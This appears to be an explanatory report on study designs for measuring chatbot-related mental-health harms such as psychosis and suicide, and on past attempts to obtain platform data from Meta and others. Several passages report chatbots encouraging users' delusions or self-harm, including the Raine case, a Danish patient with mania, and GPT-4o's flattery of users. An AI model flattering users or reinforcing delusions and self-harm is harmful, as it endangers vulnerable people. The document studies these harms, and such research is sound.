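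Among those 195 people, 5.7% of conversations concerned mental health, compared with 3.1% among the rest. They also had a larger share of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%). But the more depressed group did not use ChatGPT more often, with a median of 101 conversations against 106 for the others. Researchers would have missed these differences if they had only counted conversations and not looked at their times and topics.

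Even the full text was a weak predictor of who was depressed. When the best language-based model flagged someone as having at least moderate symptoms, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for flagging people at random. This is a reason to doubt that a provider could measure depression from its logs alone. The topic labels are also uncertain, because a language model assigned them and nobody checked them against human judgement.

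Donated histories are too few to estimate rare harms. If OpenAI is right that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a sample of 766 users would include about 0.5 such people on average. Researchers would need roughly 143,000 donors to expect 100. The largest of these donation projects, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), used 202,590 conversations from only 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used histories from 300 people who had obtained them under European data protection law.

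But chat histories that cover many months could help researchers estimate how many users show signs of psychosis or mania over a year, which OpenAI's weekly figure doesn't establish. Depending on how long episodes last, the share might be between 0.07% and 3.6%, or about one to 28 of 766 people with a full year of chats. If clinicians read the flagged conversations and confirmed more than 20 cases, long-lasting episodes alone could hardly explain OpenAI's figure, unless people with such signs were much more likely than others to donate their chats.

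Donors are rarely typical users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which recruited paid online workers in the same four countries, describes its donors as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach and willing to share. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked 767 people who had already donated ChatGPT histories to share other records as well. The 425 who agreed used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who refused. This is somewhat reassuring, but everyone in the comparison had already donated once, so it can't show whether people who would never donate are different. Three-quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month, so one company's history misses part of their exposure.

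With public collections of chats, researchers don't need to recruit donors one by one. The best known is *WildChat*, for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their chats collected anonymously. The first release held a million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. It records when and roughly where each conversation took place, and a scrambled version of the user's internet address. Another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has neither times nor user identifiers, according to *RAW* (2026), so researchers can't use it to follow anyone over time.

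WildChat's users differ from ChatGPT's in ways that are hard to measure. They did not need an OpenAI account, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that they may have lower incomes, live in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or want to test its limits. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that this setup may attract sensitive or forbidden requests. But a person in crisis may avoid a website that shares their words with researchers, and nobody knows which of these opposing biases is larger.

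An internet address is also a poor substitute for an account, since families share addresses and one person may use several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) therefore treats results about individual WildChat users with caution. It also found large numbers of prompts built from identical templates for tasks such as translation, which look more like the work of a computer program than a person chatting.

WildChat therefore can't supply a rate per user or an intensity distribution, but it could help outsiders test a classifier. OpenAI reported that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, WildChat's first release would contain about 250 such turns. Clinicians could measure a classifier's precision without a provider's help by reading the turns it flags.

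### Surveys of emotional use

National surveys include people who don't use chatbots, so researchers can use them to estimate the share of a whole country's population that does. Stanford's one-page brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, by Agnew, Moore and colleagues, reports that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults said they had used a language model for mental health purposes. The margin of sampling error is about two percentage points.

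Survey estimates of chatbot use depend heavily on how the question is worded. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 16% of American adults had used AI for social companionship and 8% of British adults used it for emotional purposes every week. The American figure counts anyone who has ever used AI this way, while the British figure counts only weekly users, so the difference does not show that Americans rely on chatbots more.

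Figures for American teenagers vary even more. In the surveys that Moore and colleagues cite, 13% used generative AI for emotional support, 52% regularly used AI for companionship, and 42% said that they or someone they knew had had an AI companion in the past year. The 42% figure can't be converted into a share of users, because many respondents could be referring to the same teenager. The GAO's figure of nearly one-fifth is for mental health advice, which need not involve companionship.

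People may also forget or conceal what they did. When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 online workers about AI use in paid studies, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used it. Donated chat histories from 408 workers showed that 68% had. The groups differed, since all 408 used ChatGPT weekly and had completed about 1,750 studies on average, but the gap is large.

An ordinary national survey cannot reliably measure rare harms. Even if all 2,000 people in a sample used ChatGPT, only one or two would show signs of psychosis or mania, and people with a delusion seldom describe it as one.

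A survey can instead recruit people at higher risk. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more reliance on AI and more chatbot behaviour that could facilitate harm. The survey can't show how common such experiences are among all users. Most participants were already receiving clinical care. If that is typical, clinics could find many people like them by asking existing patients.

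### What lawsuits bring out

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. Such cases can produce the most detailed public evidence about a single user. The filings in the Raine case show the order of events and the chatbot's messages, which no survey could recover after the boy's death.

Court records also need careful reading. ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam Raine did. It may have kept returning to the subject, but chatbots usually write more than their users, and a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. Researchers can learn little from the ratio until they separate encouragement from attempts to help.

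Each side in a lawsuit chooses which passages to quote. In the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots discouraged self-harm after more than half of the suicidal messages and encouraged it after about a tenth. From a long log with that pattern, a family's lawyers could fill a complaint with dangerous replies and the company's lawyers could fill their answer with referrals to helplines, all quoted accurately.

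Court cases are also a narrow selection, partly because people whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help have no reason to sue.

During discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, a judge can order a company to disclose whether its classifiers flagged a user and what happened next. People who donate their chats cannot provide this information. If such records covered 20 users who died by suicide and the classifiers had flagged 15 of them beforehand, that would suggest a sensitivity of 75% for cases of this kind. OpenAI has not published a sensitivity figure for such cases. However, confidentiality orders and settlements often keep these documents from researchers.

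### Simulated users

Researchers can avoid the privacy problem by inventing the users. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started with 18 reported cases of severe harm, three for each of six conditions, including psychosis, suicide and addiction. One was a 16-year-old American whose conversations with ChatGPT, like Adam Raine's, had moved from schoolwork to despair. For each case, the language model GPT-5 wrote five variations for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income:

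18 × 24 × 5 = 2,160 scenarios

GPT-5 then wrote the user's messages, which grew more disturbed as the conversation went on. The researchers sent these messages to four models and had a smaller version of GPT-5 grade the replies. About 37% of the graded replies made the situation worse. GPT-5 did best. On average, 87% of its replies were helpful, compared with 26% for a model popular for companionship and role-play.

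This method can test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, and every model receives the same messages. It can't be used to estimate how often chatbots harm people, because the researchers designed every scenario to escalate. GPT-5's lead is also somewhat uncertain, since GPT-5 wrote the messages and a related model graded the answers. The researchers tested the models without the hidden instructions that companies normally add, so the results may not apply to the finished products.

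The simulated people also could not become calmer or more distressed in response to the chatbot's replies, because GPT-5 had written all their messages in advance. Each conversation had about 18 turns, whereas the 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study exchanged an average of more than 20,000 messages with chatbots. One researcher with a background in psychology checked a random subset of the scenarios for plausibility, but plausible scenarios can still differ from what people in crisis write.

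According to Varadarajan and colleagues, no simulated clinical evaluation of a general-purpose chatbot has been shown to predict safety or outcomes among high-risk users. With real logs, researchers could check whether the simulated messages match real ones in length, tone and how distress develops, and whether the models that do best in simulation also give safer replies to real users. OpenAI could make a similar check on its own predictions because it had the real conversations. Outside researchers have far less data, and Moore and colleagues will not release their 19 logs in full because they promised to protect the people who shared them.

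## Which study designs can do without the companies' data?

Epidemiologists often measure a risk without knowing how many people face it. In 1950, British researchers linked smoking to lung cancer by asking hospital patients how much they smoked, and they needed no sales figures from tobacco companies. If researchers can do the same for chatbots, not knowing how many people use them is less of an obstacle than it seems.

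### Comparing patients with people who are well

In a case-control study, researchers recruit people who already have an illness (the cases) and similar people who do not (the controls), then ask both groups about their past. In a hypothetical example, they might recruit 200 patients with a first episode of psychosis and 400 controls of the same age and sex from the same area.

| | Heavy chatbot users | Everyone else | Total |
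|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Controls | 80 | 320 | 400 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of heavy use in the two groups:

(60 ÷ 140) ÷ (80 ÷ 320) = 1.7

With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.2 to 2.5. Because psychosis is rare, the odds ratio is close to the rate ratio, so heavy users would develop psychosis about 1.7 times as often as other people. The study doesn't need a count of ChatGPT's users, because the controls are sampled from the population the patients came from and provide an estimate of the share who use chatbots heavily, about 20%.

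Researchers can turn the odds ratio into an approximate absolute risk if they know how common the illness is. The pooled estimate by Jongsma and colleagues was 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 adults a year. Heavy users make up 30% of the patients and 20% of the population, so the rates are:

heavy users: 26.6 × 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 39.9 per 100,000 a year

everyone else: 26.6 × 0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 23.3 per 100,000 a year

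That is about 17 extra cases a year per 100,000 heavy users, or one for every 6,000. A real study would need the local incidence for people of the patients' age and sex, since the controls match the patients and not the whole population.

The arithmetic works without any company's help, but three kinds of error could each produce an odds ratio of 1.7 when chatbots do nothing.

One is confounding, in which something else leads to both heavy use and illness. Suppose that half of the patients were socially isolated before they became ill, compared with a quarter of the controls, and that half of isolated people use chatbots heavily, compared with a tenth of others. There would then be 60 heavy users among the patients (50 isolated and 10 not) and 80 among the controls (50 isolated and 30 not), as in the table. Comparing isolated patients only with isolated controls would reduce the odds ratio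 to 1. But if heavy use had caused the isolation, that adjustment would hide a real harm.

Faulty recall could have the same effect. Perhaps only 40 of the 200 patients were heavy users, the same share as among the controls, but another 20 overestimated their use because they had read about "AI psychosis" and were looking for an explanation. Researchers could avoid much of this error by asking patients and controls to export their chat histories.

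Reverse causation is harder to rule out, because psychosis often develops over months. People in the early stages "are hungry for answers", Julia Sheffield, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, told Psychiatric News, the American Psychiatric Association's newspaper (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). Researchers can try to count only the use that came before the first symptoms, but patients and families often cannot say when those symptoms began.

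Early symptoms and heavy use go together. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) gave 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 a questionnaire that screens for a raised risk of psychosis. Among the 846 who had used generative AI, 22% of those with high scores used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest, an odds ratio of 2.56. High scorers were no more likely to have tried it, so a study that recorded only whether people had ever used a chatbot would have missed this difference. A high score is not a diagnosis, and a single survey cannot show whether symptoms or heavy use came first. But if people at risk use chatbots more before they become ill, researchers should expect an odds ratio above 1 among patients even if chatbots are harmless.

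A larger sample would not solve this. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI about their health had 1.52 times the odds of screening positive for anxiety and 1.46 times the odds for depression. Chance is an unlikely explanation with so many people, but anxious people also have more health questions to ask, which could produce the same association.

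### What health records show so far

Clinics already have the patients that a case-control study would need. A group led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, searched the notes of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between September 2022 and June 2025, staff had contact with 53,974 patients and wrote 10.7 million notes about them. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each that ChatGPT had suggested, and found 181 notes about 126 patients.

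Two researchers read the notes independently and then settled their disagreements. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, including 11 with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five with eating disorders. They also found 32 patients who seemed to have used chatbots constructively, such as to learn about their illness or ease loneliness.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but Østergaard's group warns that this is not a rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes of possible harm clearly increased over time, though this may partly reflect more chatbot use and more attention to the problem. Staff may also not follow up when a patient mentions a chatbot. One Danish man with mania told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody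 asked further. His psychiatrist learned only months later, from the full log, how strongly the chatbot had encouraged his delusions.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search at Vanderbilt, covering 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers kept those with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, discarded incidental mentions, and were left with 73 people. They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no record of using a chatbot, and 17 had used one for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

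Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those with delusions about AI and 18% of the neutral users. The higher share might mean that chatbots are especially risky early in the illness, although the raters concluded that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. Clinicians may also take a fuller history at a first visit, and so hear about chatbots more often.

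Bergson and colleagues mistakenly say that their prevalence of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. Their figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose clinicians recorded a problem at any time in more than three years, while OpenAI's cover everyone who used ChatGPT in a single week, most of whom were not patients.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. About 57% of the study period fell after that date, so if the cases had been spread evenly, about 16 would have come after the release. The excess could be due to the model, which was known for flattering its users, but the number of users was also growing and clinicians were becoming more alert to such cases. Monthly counts of ChatGPT users in the hospital's area would show how much of the excess could be due to growth in users.

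Neither research team ran a case-control study, which would compare chatbot use among people with and without psychosis. In October 2026, Bergson and colleagues described the existing evidence as mainly case reports, opinion pieces and simulations, plus the Danish analysis. The obvious next step is for clinics to ask every new patient and a control group the same questions about chatbots. This takes money and clinicians' time, but it doesn't require any company's agreement.

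### Comparing each patient with themselves

Researchers can remove many confounders by comparing periods in the same person's life, an approach called a self-controlled design. Suppose that 100 people each had one hospital admission for mania during a year, and that each used a chatbot heavily for three months of it. If heavy use made no difference, about 25 admissions would fall in those three months. If 40 did, the rate ratio would be:

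(40 ÷ 3) ÷ (60 ÷ 9) = 2

Genes, sex and childhood did not change during the year, so they cannot explain this result. Sleeplessness or a bereavement could explain it, because either might lead to both heavy chatbot use and mania in the same month.

This design needs no healthy controls or count of users, but it does need dates of use, which patients can supply by exporting their chats. Someone who chats for three hours every day adds no information, because they have no period of lighter use for comparison. The results are also biased if the outcome changes later use, as can happen when a patient loses access to a phone in hospital or dies by suicide. For such events, researchers can compare the days just before with earlier days and ignore everything afterwards. Dating the onset of illness is still a problem, because a delusion may have begun months before the patient was admitted.

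### Following people over time

In a cohort study, researchers measure chatbot use first and then wait to see who becomes ill. This avoids errors of recall, and researchers can measure some kinds of use without the provider's help. In Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI, a browser extension checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those on other devices.

Cohorts work well for common outcomes such as loneliness. For psychosis, 10,000 adults followed for a year would produce fewer than three new cases at the pooled rate. Researchers could instead enrol people who already have mild symptoms and are more likely to become ill, though the results might not apply to anyone else. In countries with national health registers, they could also ask a very large sample about chatbot use and find later diagnoses in the registers.

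### Why trials are too small for rare harms

Randomised trials deal with both confounding and reverse causation, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. For a one-year trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly risks in the two groups, and 7.84 follows from the chosen power and significance level. If using a chatbot doubled the risk of psychosis from 26.6 to 53.2 per 100,000, the calculation would be:

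n = 7.84 × 0.000798 ÷ 0.000266² ≈ 88,000

To detect a doubling of risk, the trial would need about 177,000 people, half of whom would have to avoid chatbots for a year. To detect a 10% increase, it would need more than 12 million. By the same statistical standards, a case-control study could detect a doubling with about 125 patients and 250 controls, provided that 20% of the controls were heavy users. At the pooled rate, a health service covering 470,000 adults would see 125 new patients in a year.

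Existing trials are far too small to study first episodes of psychosis. Zhao and colleagues studied 625 people for two weeks, and researchers would have to repeat that trial about 160 times to expect one such episode. The 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT had 981 participants, whose conversations Phang and colleagues analysed, and researchers would have to repeat it about 50 times.

Small trials may not reliably detect effects even on common outcomes. Zhao and colleagues planned theirs to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations and found an effect on loneliness of 0.10. A single comparison of two groups would need about 3,100 people to reliably detect an effect that small, although measuring each person several times reduces the number. The estimate only just reached statistical significance, and such estimates tend to be too large. A larger share of people dropped out of the one-day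 group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. Nearly a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group had used AI when they were supposed to abstain, which would make the effect look smaller.

Trials are more useful for finding out how a harm might come about. People who gave up AI for two weeks met others in person more often, and 8% of their written comments mentioned turning to people for help or company they would have sought from AI. Østergaard proposes experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they talk to chatbots, along with clinical case reports and interviews with patients. He is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but says researchers must test the idea (Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*). Experiments like these could show that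 an agreeable chatbot strengthens a mildly false belief within an hour, but not how often such beliefs put people in hospital.

### When a company changes its chatbot

Companies sometimes create something close to an experiment by changing a chatbot for many users on a known date. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, then withdrew it from outside developers in 2026. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November.

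Researchers have studied the effects of changes to chatbots, mostly through Reddit posts. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 disruptions on 19 platforms and compared posts from before and after, using other Reddit communities to allow for wider trends. Anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal expression in the posts all rose immediately. Several of these effects were larger when the disruption took away more of the user's relationship with the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which users of the companion app Replika reacted more strongly to the removal of erotic role-play than ChatGPT users did to the arrival of GPT-5.

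The average effect across the 30 events is hard to interpret, because Do and colleagues selected events partly by their results. They included a change only if users had lost access completely or there was evidence that users had reacted badly. People may also come to Reddit because they are upset, so the average post can show more distress even if no individual has become more distressed.

These studies also measure the harm of losing a chatbot, which is weak evidence about the harm of using one. Someone who grieves for GPT-4o may have been better off with it, or may have depended on it in a way that was already harmful. Researchers could distinguish these two cases only by following the same people well past the first shock.

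Studying what changes after a new model is released comes closer to answering the right question. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o came out and long before the subject drew public attention. Publicity therefore cannot explain why the rise began, though it might explain the cases at Vanderbilt. But people who write about being attached to a chatbot have not necessarily been harmed by it.

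Results also depend on the choice of comparison group. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit posts by AI companion users with those of several control groups. The companion users' posting frequency rose relative to one group, but not significantly relative to another.

None of these analyses used diagnoses, hospital visits or deaths. Character.AI's ban might make such a study possible, because researchers could compare emergency visits for self-harm among 16- and 17-year-olds, who lost access, with visits among 18- and 19-year-olds, who kept it. But an effect would be hard to detect, because most teenagers never used the product heavily. Suppose 2% of the younger group did, and heavy use doubled their risk of self-harm. If they all stopped and their risk returned to normal, visits in the age group would fall by only 2%. In an area with 1,000 visits a year, chance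 alone can move the total by about 6% in either direction. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 (Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). If the service closes, researchers will have a second date to study, when adults lose access too.

Some people also get round a ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that software developers in Italy became 8.7% less productive immediately after the country blocked ChatGPT. Some Italians kept using it through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, so the estimate averages developers who lost access with developers who kept it. If half of them kept access, the effect on those who lost it would have been about twice as large. A study of mental health would face the same problem, and users who switched to another chatbot would make it worse.

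Outages give people less time to find workarounds, but they are too short to affect most illnesses. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) mentions the Cloudflare failure of November 2025, which disrupted ChatGPT and other online services at once. Researchers could not have attributed any change in calls to crisis lines during those hours to the loss of ChatGPT alone.

### What provider data would add

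| Design | What researchers can learn without providers | What provider data would add |
|---|---|---|
| Case-control study | Whether patients used chatbots more, and roughly how many extra cases that implies | Exact hours of use before the first symptoms |
| Self-controlled study | Whether episodes cluster in periods of heavy use | Dates for people who have died or cannot export their chats, and the model version on each date |
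| Cohort study | Links with common outcomes such as loneliness | Enough users, if linked to health records, to study psychosis and suicide |
| Randomised trial | Short-term effects on mood, beliefs and social life | Random assignment of model versions to millions of users |
| Search of health records | The cases that clinicians noticed | Monthly user counts for the area the clinic serves |
| Natural experiment | Changes in public posts or hospital visits | Who lost access, where they lived and how much they had used the chatbot |

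The lack of user counts is therefore not the main obstacle to finding out whether heavy chatbot use in general goes with a higher risk of psychosis. User counts matter more to a regulator deciding about one product. In the case-control example, 20% of the controls were heavy users of some chatbot, and detecting a doubling of risk took about 125 patients and 250 controls. If only 2% were heavy users of a particular companion app, the study would need about 850 patients and 1,700 controls. The health service that sees 125 new patients a year would need almost seven years to recruit that many, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

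## What happened when researchers sought data from social media and games companies?

Researchers were asking technology companies for usage data long before ChatGPT. They have tried shared datasets, joint experiments, collection tools that needed no permission, court documents, and logs that users agreed to release. They have tested each approach on a large product, and most of the problems they met would recur with chatbots.

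### A dataset that arrived late and incomplete

In April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily announced a partnership called Social Science One. Facebook would supply the data, charitable foundations would pay for the research, and academics would choose the projects. Facebook would have no right to approve papers before publication.

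The main dataset covered web links shared on Facebook and counted how many users in each country and age group had viewed or clicked on them. King and Persily expected the work to take about two months, but it took twenty, largely because Facebook and the academics could not agree on how to protect users' privacy. In 2019 the foundations threatened to pull out. The full dataset came out in February 2020 and described about 38 million links.

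Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect individuals, using a method called differential privacy. Noise of a few dozen clicks makes no practical difference to a link with 100,000 clicks, but it makes a count of 20 useless. Counts of rare psychological harms, broken down by age and region, would often be that small.

A worse problem came to light in September 2021, when Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the dataset did not match a report on popular content that Facebook had published the month before. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not determine. Researchers had been working with the data for a year and a half.

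Researchers can allow for noise if they know how much was added, but not for an omission nobody has told them about. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and a classifier flags 250 people in one half and 750 in the other, or 0.1% overall. If an export accidentally drops the second half, researchers will find 0.05%, and nothing in the data will look wrong. Giglietto found Facebook's error only because the company had published overlapping figures elsewhere. Chatbot providers publish so few numbers that an outsider would have little to compare an export with.

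The delay would also matter more for chatbots. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for about 15 months, so a dataset that took 20 months to negotiate could have arrived after OpenAI had replaced the model it described.

### Experiments run jointly with Meta

To study the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) worked more closely with outside researchers. Two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose the other outside researchers and led the project with Meta's staff. The teams registered their hypotheses in advance. Meta paid for the studies but not for the academics' time, and the academics had the final say over the papers' conclusions.

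The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Three of them reported experiments in which Meta changed what more than 20,000 consenting Facebook users saw for three months. One replaced the usual algorithmic feed with posts in chronological order, one removed reshared posts, and one reduced content from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes measurably reduced political polarisation.

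Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He considered the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. Meta's staff handled the raw data and understood the company's systems far better than the academics did, so the academics could not ask about records they didn't know existed.

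The experiment with the time-ordered feed ran from late September to late December 2020, and its control group kept the usual algorithm. But around the election, Facebook introduced emergency measures to limit false claims about voting. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that these measures had cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by at least 24%. Readers of the original paper might have concluded that Facebook's ordinary algorithm shows people less misinformation than a time-ordered feed does, even though the algorithm had been temporarily changed for part of the experiment.

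The original researchers stood by their findings. Random assignment makes their study a fair comparison of the two feeds during those months, but the study can't show how the feeds would have compared in an ordinary autumn.

The same thing could easily happen in a chatbot trial. Suppose a provider gives half of its heavy users reminders to take breaks, and two weeks later updates the model for everyone so that it refers distressed people to crisis lines more often. The reminders might then seem useless because the update helped most of the people the reminders would have helped. Outside researchers would need a dated record of every change to the model, its hidden instructions and its safeguards, including changes the provider considered irrelevant to the trial.

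The election project also produced one of the largest experiments on social media and well-being. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) compared people who deactivated an account for six weeks with people who deactivated it for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. According to Reason (2025), the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta.

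These effects are small. With a difference of 0.060 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person from the six-week group would be better off than a randomly chosen person from the one-week group about 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But small average changes can matter across a large population. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score rises by that much, the share of people below the old cutoff for the worst-off 5% falls to about 4.4%.

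A simple two-group trial would need about 8,700 people to detect an effect of 0.060 reliably. Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI had 625 participants. Meta's help therefore made a precise estimate possible and let Allcott and colleagues look at smaller groups. In exploratory analyses, they found that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect mainly from women under 25.

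But the researchers could estimate the size of the effect without Meta's help. In 2018, a team that included Allcott and Gentzkow had paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that this improved their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations.

### Access that a company can end

Researchers at New York University tried to collect data without asking Facebook for permission. Their Ad Observatory project gave volunteers a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them and the information about whom each advertiser was targeting. Thousands of people installed it. Facebook objected that this was unauthorised scraping (automated copying from a website), and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut them off from its official research tools.

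Facebook said it was complying with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. An agency official replied that the order did not bar the company from making exceptions for research in the public interest. The researchers could have gone to court, but they had already lost access.

Some chatbot research relies on similar tools, such as the browser extension in Zhao and colleagues' trial. If OpenAI blocked such an extension halfway through a trial, the researchers would have only participants' own reports, which differed from the logs in Zhao and colleagues' trial.

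Official tools have not been much safer. Twitter, now X, had given academics free access to its archive of public posts through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer program request data from another. The company withdrew this access in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*), after Elon Musk took over in autumn 2022. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists had used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. People had to apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, and many journalists did not qualify.

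According to *Can we fix access to platform data*, these tools had only ever provided part of the public data, and they left out deleted posts, the reasons for deleting them and the companies' internal practices. The same article describes how Twitter sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, for scraping data. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, but a small organisation may avoid work that could get it sued, even if it expects to win.

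Losing access does the most damage to research on trends. If a researcher has measured something every month for two years and the data stop in the month a new safeguard starts, the researcher can't tell whether the safeguard worked. Access can end because a company fails, as well as because it is hostile to research. After Character.AI's bankruptcy, any researcher relying on a voluntary agreement with the company would have to hope that a court or a buyer honoured it.

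### Leaked research and court documents

Much of what the public knows about Meta's own research on teenagers comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021), arguing that on 11 of 12 issues, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram made things better than said it made things worse.

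Both statements came from the same research, and the dispute is partly about the denominator. The one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body image issues. If 40% of girls had such issues, about 13% of all girls would have said Instagram made those issues worse. The percentages also can't establish whether Instagram helped or harmed girls, because they are based on what girls believed it had done to them. Outsiders could debate this only because someone had leaked the slides, after which Meta released two of the presentations with its own annotations.

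Lawsuits have since revealed more about the companies' internal research. In November 2025, Reuters reported on a court filing about a 2020 Meta project in which people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. According to the filing, Meta ended the project and did not publish the results. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. It may have been, since people who expect a break to help are likely to report that it did. But publishing the study would have let others judge the method.

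At a trial in August 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, learned of evidence that employees had limited how much data on teenagers' safety he saw. He called this "news to me" (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). Three months later, McQue (2026), in *Project Gryffindor*, used internal documents to challenge Meta's claim that it had launched a programme for schools to keep teenagers safe.

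Documents like these are good evidence of what a company knew and intended, but poor evidence of how common harm is, because lawyers look for proof of knowledge or negligence and have little reason to ask for a representative sample. They also come out years late. The 2020 project became public five years after Meta ran it, and a chatbot provider might replace its models many times in that period.

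Court cases can also raise new questions that researchers can answer only with company data. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement, subject to court approval, that includes default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to determine independently whether these measures work.

### Instagram records with users' consent

The closest precedent for sharing chatbot records is a pilot that Meta and the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, announced in January 2024. Researchers recruit young people, survey them about their well-being and ask permission to link the answers to their Instagram records. According to *RFP for Instagram Data Access Pilot* (2024), the Center and an academic editorial board choose the studies without Meta's involvement.

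The pilot has strong protections against selective publication. Reviewers assess each study's questions and methods before the researchers collect any data, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Meta sees which variables a team has requested, but at that stage it does not know who the researchers are or what they expect to find.

However, Meta decides which data the pilot includes. Meta's *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026) lists the available records, which the table below compares with their nearest equivalents at a chatbot provider.

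| Instagram record | Does Meta share it? | Chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each session | Yes | Hours of use and time of day |
| Time and type of each direct message sent | Yes | Time of each message |
| Join date, settings and use of safety features | Yes | Account history and settings such as memory |
| Text of posts, comments and messages | No | Session logs |
| Anything Meta infers about a user | No | Classifier flags |
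| Records of accounts closed before delivery | No | Records of people who left, perhaps after a crisis |

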